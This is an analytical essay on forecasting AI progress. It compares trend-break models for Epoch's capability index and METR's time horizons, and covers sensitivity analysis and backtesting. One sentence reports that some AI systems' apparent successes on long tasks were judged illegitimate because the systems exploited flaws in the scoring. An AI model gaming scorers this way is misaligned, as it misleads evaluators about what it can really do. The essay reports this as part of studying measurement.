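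Record scores also break the assumption of independent errors. Each record has to beat the last, so a system with an overestimated score can keep later, more capable systems from setting a record. The best of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, and this bias grows as more systems compete. If companies release more models each year, the record can rise faster even if the typical model improves at the same pace. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of curves tried to limit a related problem by interpolating between records, so that a busier release schedule wouldn't look like faster progress.

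Epoch tested the stability of its December result by randomly drawing 2,000 new datasets from the original, each with some systems repeated and others missing. The two-line model had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. This figure isn't the probability that the break is real, partly because repeated points make patterns look clearer than they are. The 90% interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one.

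The break date in METR's series is uncertain too. One forecaster repeatedly fitted two lines to the logarithms of METR's record horizons, dropping a random fifth of the points each time. The median break date was in late April 2024, about six months before Epoch's, and 5% of the dates fell at or before the start of 2023. The forecaster favored reasoning models as the explanation, but the first one came out in September 2024, after the median break date.

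### A jump or a steeper slope

A trend can shift in two ways. In a jump, the level rises once and growth then continues at the old rate. In a change of slope, growth speeds up, so the gap from the old trend keeps widening. A forecaster who mistakes a jump for a change of slope will project faster growth for years and predict levels that are far too high.

Epoch's December model doesn't allow jumps, because its two lines have to meet. The next table adds two models that allow a jump, fitted to the same 17 scores. Both put the jump at 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The last column shows each model extended to 9 June 2026.

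| Model | Points per year, before and after | RSS | BIC | Forecast for June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 10.9 throughout | 237 | 50.4 | 156.9 |
| Lines that meet in April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 | 138 | 47.0 | 162.9 |
| Jump of 7.1 points, same slope | 8.8 throughout | 161 | 46.7 | 156.0 |
| Jump of 4.7 points, new slope | 8.3, then 13.5 | 133 | 46.3 | 161.1 |

The three models with a break have almost the same BIC. A one-time jump with no lasting acceleration explained the December 2025 data about as well as a near-doubling of the growth rate. The comparison slightly favours the two jump models, because their date came from outside the scores and so doesn't count as a parameter. Counting it would raise their BICs to 49.5 and 49.1, still below the single line's.

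Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on the index on 9 June 2026, close to the forecasts of the two models with a steeper slope and more than 6 points above the forecast of the pure jump. Epoch had re-estimated the index by then, but this had generally changed earlier records by only about a point. The growth rate therefore increased, though the scores available in December 2025 weren't enough to establish this.

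### Why Epoch's September figures are different

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a new version of the analysis. It sorted systems by type instead of date and fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting models without reasoning. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6, a ratio of about 2.2, compared with 1.85 in December.

The earlier slope fell from 8 to 6 mainly because the September data start later. The December series begins in 2021 and includes the big gains up to GPT-4. The September series leaves out everything before 2023, so its slower line begins with GPT-4, whose unusually high score for its date flattens the line.

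The later slope fell from 15.5 to 14 partly because the September lines don't have to meet. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line is about 4.7 points above the other, the jump shown in the last row of the table. Lines that have to meet can reach the higher level only by climbing, so they turn upwards sooner and rise more steeply. This also helps explain why the December analysis dated the break to April, five months before the first reasoning models.

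Some models' scores also changed when Epoch re-estimated the index. Gemini 3 Pro's went from 154.0 in the December data to 153.1 in the September data, and o3-pro's went from 148.8 to 147.5.

The December and September tables differ most on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The December table gives it a score of 132.3 and a date in May 2024. The September table lists two versions, one from May 2024 with 127.2 and one from September with 132.7. The December series therefore seems to have paired the later version's score with the earlier version's date. Without that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets the record in June 2024 with 130.0. Refitting the two lines then moves the break about a month later, to early May, so the estimated date is sensitive to a single entry. The refit also widens the BIC gap from about 3.5 to 4.9, which strengthens the case for a break.

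Sorting by type also has a weakness, because the slower series isn't very straight. The best score without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which came out almost a year later, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The figure of 6 points a year averages a flat period and a fast one. Models without reasoning were also improving quickly in 2024, so reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration.

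### Could both series share an artefact?

The ECI and METR's time horizons both began growing faster in 2024. The critic who argued in August 2026 that no measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals suggested that a change in the tests might have caused both accelerations. If so, the two measures don't independently confirm that AI progress sped up.

Many of the ECI's benchmarks from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. By the critic's estimate, they also separate similar systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's suite also mixes different kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single steps that take seconds, and most of the rest are longer projects. Because a project depends on many steps going right, a small gain in reliability at each step can produce a large gain in completed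 projects. METR's scores began rising faster at about the point where the best systems had solved a quarter of the tasks. In both series, a shift in the kind of task that separates the best systems could therefore make steady progress look like acceleration.

One reply is that the ECI formula gives each benchmark its own slope, α, so a benchmark on which scores rise steeply with capability doesn't bend the trend by itself. The critic accepts this only if every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same shape. The separate slopes also don't help if the mix of subjects changes, because a single score then measures something slightly different from before.

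Both sides can explain why Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. The critic would expect that result from a single benchmark whose difficulty doesn't change partway through. Epoch points out that systems get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably.

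The objection is stronger against the comparison of slopes than against the recent slope. The best time horizons doubled about every 97 days from early 2025 to early 2026, when they were well past METR's short tasks, so a change of tests in 2024 can't have produced that growth. The change may have made earlier growth look too slow, in which case capabilities sped up by less than the doubling of the ECI's slope suggests. Forecasters need to settle this if they expect further accelerations, but not if they extend the recent rate on the current tests.

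### The ECI record in late 2026

The ECI record rose from 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in early November. That is about 27 points a year, nearly twice the rate since September 2024. But this rate depends on only two scores, and it falls to 22 points a year when measured from GPT-5.5 Pro in April, or 21 when measured from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025.

The two scores may also come from different versions of the index. The June score is in the data that Epoch used on 1 September. The score of 174 comes from a chart by Globaia, a group that makes data visualisations. That chart puts GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's September table gives the original GPT-4 a score of 126.2. Epoch may have re-estimated the index in between, or Globaia may have used the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is 121.9 in Epoch's table.

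Only a large mismatch between versions could explain the whole increase. Each point of error in the gap changes the yearly rate by about 2.4 points, so the gap would have to be almost 6 points too wide for the true rate to be 14 points a year. Recent records moved by only about a point between December and September. Revisions could be larger near the top of the scale, though, because Epoch fixes the index only at 130 and 150.

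Epoch's September trend is a better test than the two-point rate because Epoch published it before the November score. It predicts 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. The new record is just inside the upper limit, but it is 6 points above the trend line, and none of the 13 systems used to fit the line was more than about 2 points from it. The interval is wider than that scatter alone would make it because it also allows for errors in the scores. Adding the new record to the fit would raise the slope from about 14 points a year to between 15 and 16.

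More records would help, but they accumulate slowly. If the scatter stays at about 1.2 points and a new record arrives every eight weeks, the standard error of the slope after a break would be about 5 points a year with three records and about 2 with six. Six records would be enough to tell a rate of 27 points a year from one of 14 with confidence, but they would span about nine months.

Forecasters faced the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, when the choice of measure could affect whether the model looked like the start of a break from the trend. Todd found it slightly above METR's trend for the 50% horizon, though well within the interval, and on or slightly below the trend for the 80% horizon.

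### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Company data can include unreleased models, which gives the tester more data points. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main study of this kind. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

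METR fitted separate slopes before and after October 2025 to scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Globaia's summary, the slope rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects the uncertainty in one analysis. Lorica reports that the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 in other analyses of the benchmarks and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace.

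The lower figure of 1.4 is closer to the change at the frontier if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, because part of its speedup was then catching up. But 1.4 is too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, because their early scores are then too high.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, made the case for catching up in a comment of November 2026. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's about twofold in late 2025, so each company had one break, and the frontier's pace hasn't quadrupled. On this view, Anthropic's break may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. A forecaster who adds Anthropic's break to the frontier's earlier one could therefore count one cause twice.

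A jump is also hard to tell from a change of slope in Anthropic's data. dprkay redrew the chart with both a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and a milder increase in slope, and noted that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones. They may be versions of the same underlying models, in which case the chart has fewer independent points than it seems to. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with about 10²⁷ FLOP. That would fit the industry's long-run trend but might be a large increase for Anthropic, in which case the jump could be temporary.

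The same ambiguity affects forecasts for 2027, because METR's scores fit both a one-time speedup and continuing acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled once and then stays constant, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate. If each gain in AI speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years of progress, according to Globaia.

Even a clear changepoint wouldn't show what caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below 50%. Outsiders can't check either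 estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

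## Sensitivity analysis and testing on later data

METR's estimates of the speedup at Anthropic varied widely across analyses. Comparing them is a form of sensitivity analysis, which means repeating an estimate under other reasonable choices to see how much the result changes. Forecasters can also backtest a forecast to check its accuracy, by fitting it to early data only and then scoring it on later data.

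### Running every reasonable combination

Psychologists developed systematic kinds of sensitivity analysis in the 2010s, after many published findings had failed to replicate. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to handle the many small decisions researchers make before they calculate anything, such as whom to exclude and how to group answers. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the reasonable options for each decision, run the analysis with every combination and report all the results.

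Steegen and colleagues tried this on a finding that the menstrual cycle affects religiosity in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The result depended on five decisions, including which days of the cycle to count as fertile. Reasonable alternatives gave 120 versions of the first study's data. Only seven produced a statistically significant effect, meaning one that would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect, and chance alone would produce about six.

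*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015; journal version 2020) proposed a similar method, which sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve, with marks under each point to show which choices produced it. The paper applied this method to a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. It found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data, which varied in choices such as which storms to leave out and how to rate a name's femininity. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 of the analyses supported the claim with a statistically significant result.

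They also test all the results together. For the hurricanes, they shuffled the names among the storms to remove any real link between names and deaths, then ran all 1,728 analyses on each shuffled dataset to see what chance would produce. According to FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a reference entry on research methods, the method differs from a multiverse analysis in this joint test and in its style of plot.

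To test whether an AI trend is accelerating, a forecaster could simulate many series that grow at a constant rate with realistic scatter, run every analysis on each, and count how often the simulated series show as much acceleration as the real data. Shuffling the release dates wouldn't work, because it would destroy the growth as well as any acceleration.

### A small grid for an AI forecast

Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 wants to know when AI systems will reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The list of choices might have four entries:

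- **Start date.** The window opens in 2019, 2023 or 2024.
- **Inclusion rule.** The estimates use all of METR's tasks or only the private ones, which companies are less likely to have trained on.
- **Scale.** The forecaster extends the trend on a logarithmic scale or on a linear one.
- **Curve.** Every doubling takes the same time, or each takes 10% less than the last.

A straight line from GPT-2 to o3, plotted in minutes, would take more than 500 years to reach 167 hours, and its prediction for February 2026 was already far too low. Excluding the linear scale leaves twelve combinations. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours on all tasks and 7.2 hours on private ones, and applies the doubling times METR had published in January for its revised suite. For simplicity, it uses the same doubling times for both sets of tasks.

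| Start of window | All tasks, equal doublings | All tasks, shrinking doublings | Private tasks, equal doublings | Private tasks, shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | February 2028 | November 2027 | July 2028 | February 2028 |
| 2023 | June 2027 | April 2027 | September 2027 | June 2027 |
| 2024 | January 2027 | November 2026 | March 2027 | January 2027 |

The forecast dates span 20 months. Moving the start of the window from 2019 to 2024 shifts the date by 12 to 16 months, while changing the tasks or the curve shifts it by at most five. A forecaster using this grid should therefore put the most effort into justifying the start date. The curve would matter far more for a more distant target, because if doubling times keep shrinking at the 2024 window's rate, the horizon becomes infinite in July 2028.

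### What a grid can't settle

The forecaster still decides which analyses go on the list. Keeping the linear scale would have moved the latest date to the 26th century, and dropping the 2019 window would have put every date before October 2027. Short et al. (2026), in a guide to multiverse analysis, observe that researchers can often defend such choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent people will list different analyses, but argue that publishing all the results at least shows whether two researchers disagree about which analyses are valid or have only picked different results from similar lists.

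For the same reason, the share of combinations that give a particular answer isn't a probability. If the forecaster added a window for every month of 2024, most of the grid would show early dates, even without any new evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues try to limit this by leaving out near-duplicate analyses.

Agreement among the forecasts in a grid is also weak evidence, because every combination uses the same data. All twelve forecasts above start from METR's results for one system, Opus 4.6. If its true horizon were half the estimate, every date in the table would be too early, and the dates that assume a constant doubling time would be too early by 3 to 6.5 months.

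### METR's 10,000 perturbations

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues tested their own forecast for month-long tasks by changing the data at random. For each source of uncertainty, they made 10,000 altered versions of the data and recalculated the date each time. They varied:

- **the tasks**, by drawing a new set from the original one, so that some tasks appeared more than once and others not at all;
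- **the attempts** at each task, in the same way;
- **the AI systems** in the trend, in the same way;
- **the settings of the fit**, such as whether large groups of similar tasks count for less;
- **the human times**, by multiplying each task's length by a random factor based on how much people's times differ.

With all of these combined, the central estimate was late 2029, and the middle 80% of dates ran from late 2028 to early 2031. Most of the spread came from the limited set of tasks and attempts.

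They varied the start date separately. When they fitted only the six systems from 2024 and 2025, half of the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028, before the earliest date in the main range, which all the random changes together had produced.

The random factors for human times also had little effect partly because they were independent, so tasks that came out too long offset others that came out too short. An error shared by many tasks wouldn't cancel out. Kwa and colleagues warned that systematic biases might matter more than anything they had varied, and that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real work.

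### How modelling choices affect recent horizons

A year later, METR published a note on how much its horizons depend on the estimation method. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which penalized steep success curves (regularization) and so made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong system succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so its curve drops to 50% only near the longest ones, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0.

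A few failures on easy tasks can have the same effect. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so occasional failures on them make the fitted curve shallower. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

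METR then tried other curves, including several that are less sensitive to such failures. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted each curve and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every system predicted them best. Nguyen and Fithian used the same kind of check for their flexible curve. This check measures how well a curve predicts unfamiliar tasks, not how well a trend predicts future systems.

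Errors in the human completion times are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. This probably inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. Capping every task's length at 8 hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

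METR also estimated the effect of noise in the human times by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This adjustment lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and from 7 hours 11 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. Three other success curves gave similar results, with adjusted horizons ranging from 5 hours 9 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes across the eight combinations of curve and task set. METR considers the adjustment very uncertain and can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

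Most of these corrections lower recent horizons, but not all do. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's task lengths ignore, raises horizons by 28 to 47%. In the other direction, Metavert reports that when METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate because the systems had exploited flaws in the scoring.

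METR thinks the selection of tasks matters more than any of its modelling choices. It has only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and a different selection could often double or halve a horizon. The published intervals already include this uncertainty, and the alternative estimates generally fall inside them, though the lowest for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 9 minutes, is just below its interval.

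### Which choices change the growth rate

A correction changes the growth rate only if it multiplies the horizons of early and late systems by different factors.

| Choice or error | Effect on horizons | Effect on growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| All human times too long by the same factor | All too long by that factor | None |
| 80% horizon instead of 50% | About five times shorter | Almost none |
| Taking account of people's failures | 28 to 47% longer | Less than 10% |
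| Penalty for steep success curves | Too long for strong systems, too short for weak ones | Growth looks too fast |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, mostly within 10% for others | Slower growth if the window ends with Opus 4.6 |
| Human times too short for easy tasks only | Too short for older systems | Growth looks too fast |
| Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 | None | Doubling time falls from 197 days to 89 |

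Correcting the newest system's estimate changes the doubling time most in short windows. The 97-day doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, for example, depends on the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Using the noise-adjusted 7 hours 38 minutes instead gives 118 days, and the adjusted figure for private tasks gives 143. METR found that the noise made little difference to estimates for systems before Opus 4.5, so the Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate should stay about the same. Over the seven years from GPT-2, the largest of these corrections lengthens the doubling time only from 177 days to 193.

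Kwa and colleagues had the opposite problem, an error in the easy tasks, when they applied their method to the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified. Contractors had estimated in broad bands how long its tasks take people. The analysis counted each task in the shortest band, under 15 minutes, as 3.9 minutes, but the four that METR timed took people 33 minutes on average. Two tasks in the band from one to four hours took about as long as expected. This made the horizons of older systems far too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and over 6 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's horizon was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was around 70 days, compared with 104 on METR's tasks for systems of the same year.

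The regularization mistake affected the trend less than one might expect. After the correction, Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the window starting in 2023 (95% interval: 104 to 158 days), almost the same as the 131 days METR had published in January. But newer systems had been added to the data since then, and their rapid progress may have hidden part of the correction's effect.

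### Epoch AI's backtest

Sensitivity analysis can't show which of several reasonable forecasts is right, so forecasters need to test them on data that played no part in the fit. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues ran this kind of test in reverse, fitting a trend to systems from 2023 onwards, using only their longer tasks, and checking it against older systems. The recent systems gave a doubling time of 191 days and the full record gave 212, which seemed to confirm a single steady trend. With newer systems and tasks, the gap has since widened, with a doubling time of 131 days for the recent systems and 197 for the full record.

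Epoch AI ran a much larger backtest in April 2026 to find out whether progress had accelerated. It used four measures:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index that Epoch built from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath;
- a similar index based on WeirdML V2.

Epoch prepared each series in four ways. One kept only record holders, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by holding each record until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between consecutive records.

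It fitted eight curves to each version. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola. The six in between were a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for other models), a line with at most one break (chosen by the BIC), and four kinds of smooth acceleration.

Epoch scored the curves with expanding-window testing, which imitates a forecaster who updates as new systems come out. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the end of the data. Each curve's error was the square root of its average squared miss. Epoch calculated this error for the next observation and for all observations within three, six, nine and twelve months, and used the six-month error as its main test.

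Finally, Epoch checked whether the best-performing curve still came out ahead when some of the data were removed. It dropped one system at a time or, in the daily series, a tenth of the days at a time. Any curve that outperformed the original best one in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best performers.

On three of the four measures (the ECI, time horizons and mathematics), a single straight line did worse than a pair of lines, which did best overall. The pair included a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and growth two to three times as fast afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch concluded that progress had sped up but couldn't determine the exact growth rate. The broad result was the same for all four ways of preparing the data.

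On WeirdML V2, the single straight line did best, perhaps because recent training hasn't targeted the conditions of that test. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. If this explanation is right, progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. But WeirdML has little data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a real acceleration.

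### How much the backtest can show

Epoch's study combines a backtest with a kind of multiverse analysis, covering 128 combinations of four measures, four data preparations and eight curves. Agreement among these combinations is weaker evidence than agreement among 128 independent results would be, because three of the four preparations use the same record holders and many of the same systems appear in all four measures.

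The winning pair of lines also benefits from hindsight. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, so nobody could have fitted a separate line for such models in June 2024. The backtest is evidence that the distinction is useful now that people know about it, but it doesn't show that forecasters would have predicted the acceleration. The next change could come from something that no dataset yet treats as a category.

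The test periods also overlap heavily. Only three non-overlapping half-years fit between June 2024 and April 2026, and only two for WeirdML, where testing began in January 2025. A curve that happened to match the 2025 data could therefore win many of the individual comparisons.

A more basic problem is that six months is too short to distinguish curves that later diverge enormously. The three invented curves used earlier to compare logistic, exponential and hyperbolic growth are still close together after six months.

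| Time from today | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.8 hours | 2 hours | 3.0 hours |
| One year | 3.0 hours | 4 hours | 9.3 hours |
| Three years | 8.8 hours | 64 hours | 33,000 hours |

After six months, the highest forecast is 1.7 times the lowest, which is within the usual error of a single METR estimate. After three years, it is several thousand times the lowest. An accurate six-month forecast mostly requires the right current level and roughly the right recent slope, which several curves can provide.

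The growth rate can also change after the test ends. Most of Epoch's test period came before the speedup that METR found at Anthropic from October 2025, so its results provide little evidence about which curves forecast well at the new pace.

Longer tests would be more relevant to forecasts for 2030, but there is barely enough data for them. METR's series starts in 2019 and is long enough for only two separate three-year tests, the first of which would have to begin with GPT-2 alone. The record for training compute is longer, so the 2018 forecasts could be checked over five years.

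### Scoring a forecast made in advance

Forecasts published before the results exist avoid hindsight. Cotra's January 2026 forecast, for example, gave percentiles as well as a median, so readers could see how surprising each new result was. METR's January doubling times allow a similar test because METR published them before Opus 4.6 came out.

By 20 November 2026, the best systems reportedly had a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. The next table compares this with the horizons projected from three starting points using each doubling time.

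| Start of window | From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | From Opus 4.6, all tasks, 12 hours | From Opus 4.6, private tasks, 7.2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 hours | 33 hours | 20 hours |
| 2023 | 29 hours | 55 hours | 33 hours |
| 2024 | 143 hours | 114 hours | 68 hours |

The 2019 window gives the closest forecast when starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and the 2023 window gives the closest in the other two columns. The first column isn't a fair test of foresight, because the rates are partly based on systems newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The middle column seems to support the slow long-run trend, but METR's checks suggest that 12 hours may have been too high, which would make later growth look slower than it was. Kinniment and colleagues also used a new set of tasks for the November measurements, so part of any difference could come from the change of test.
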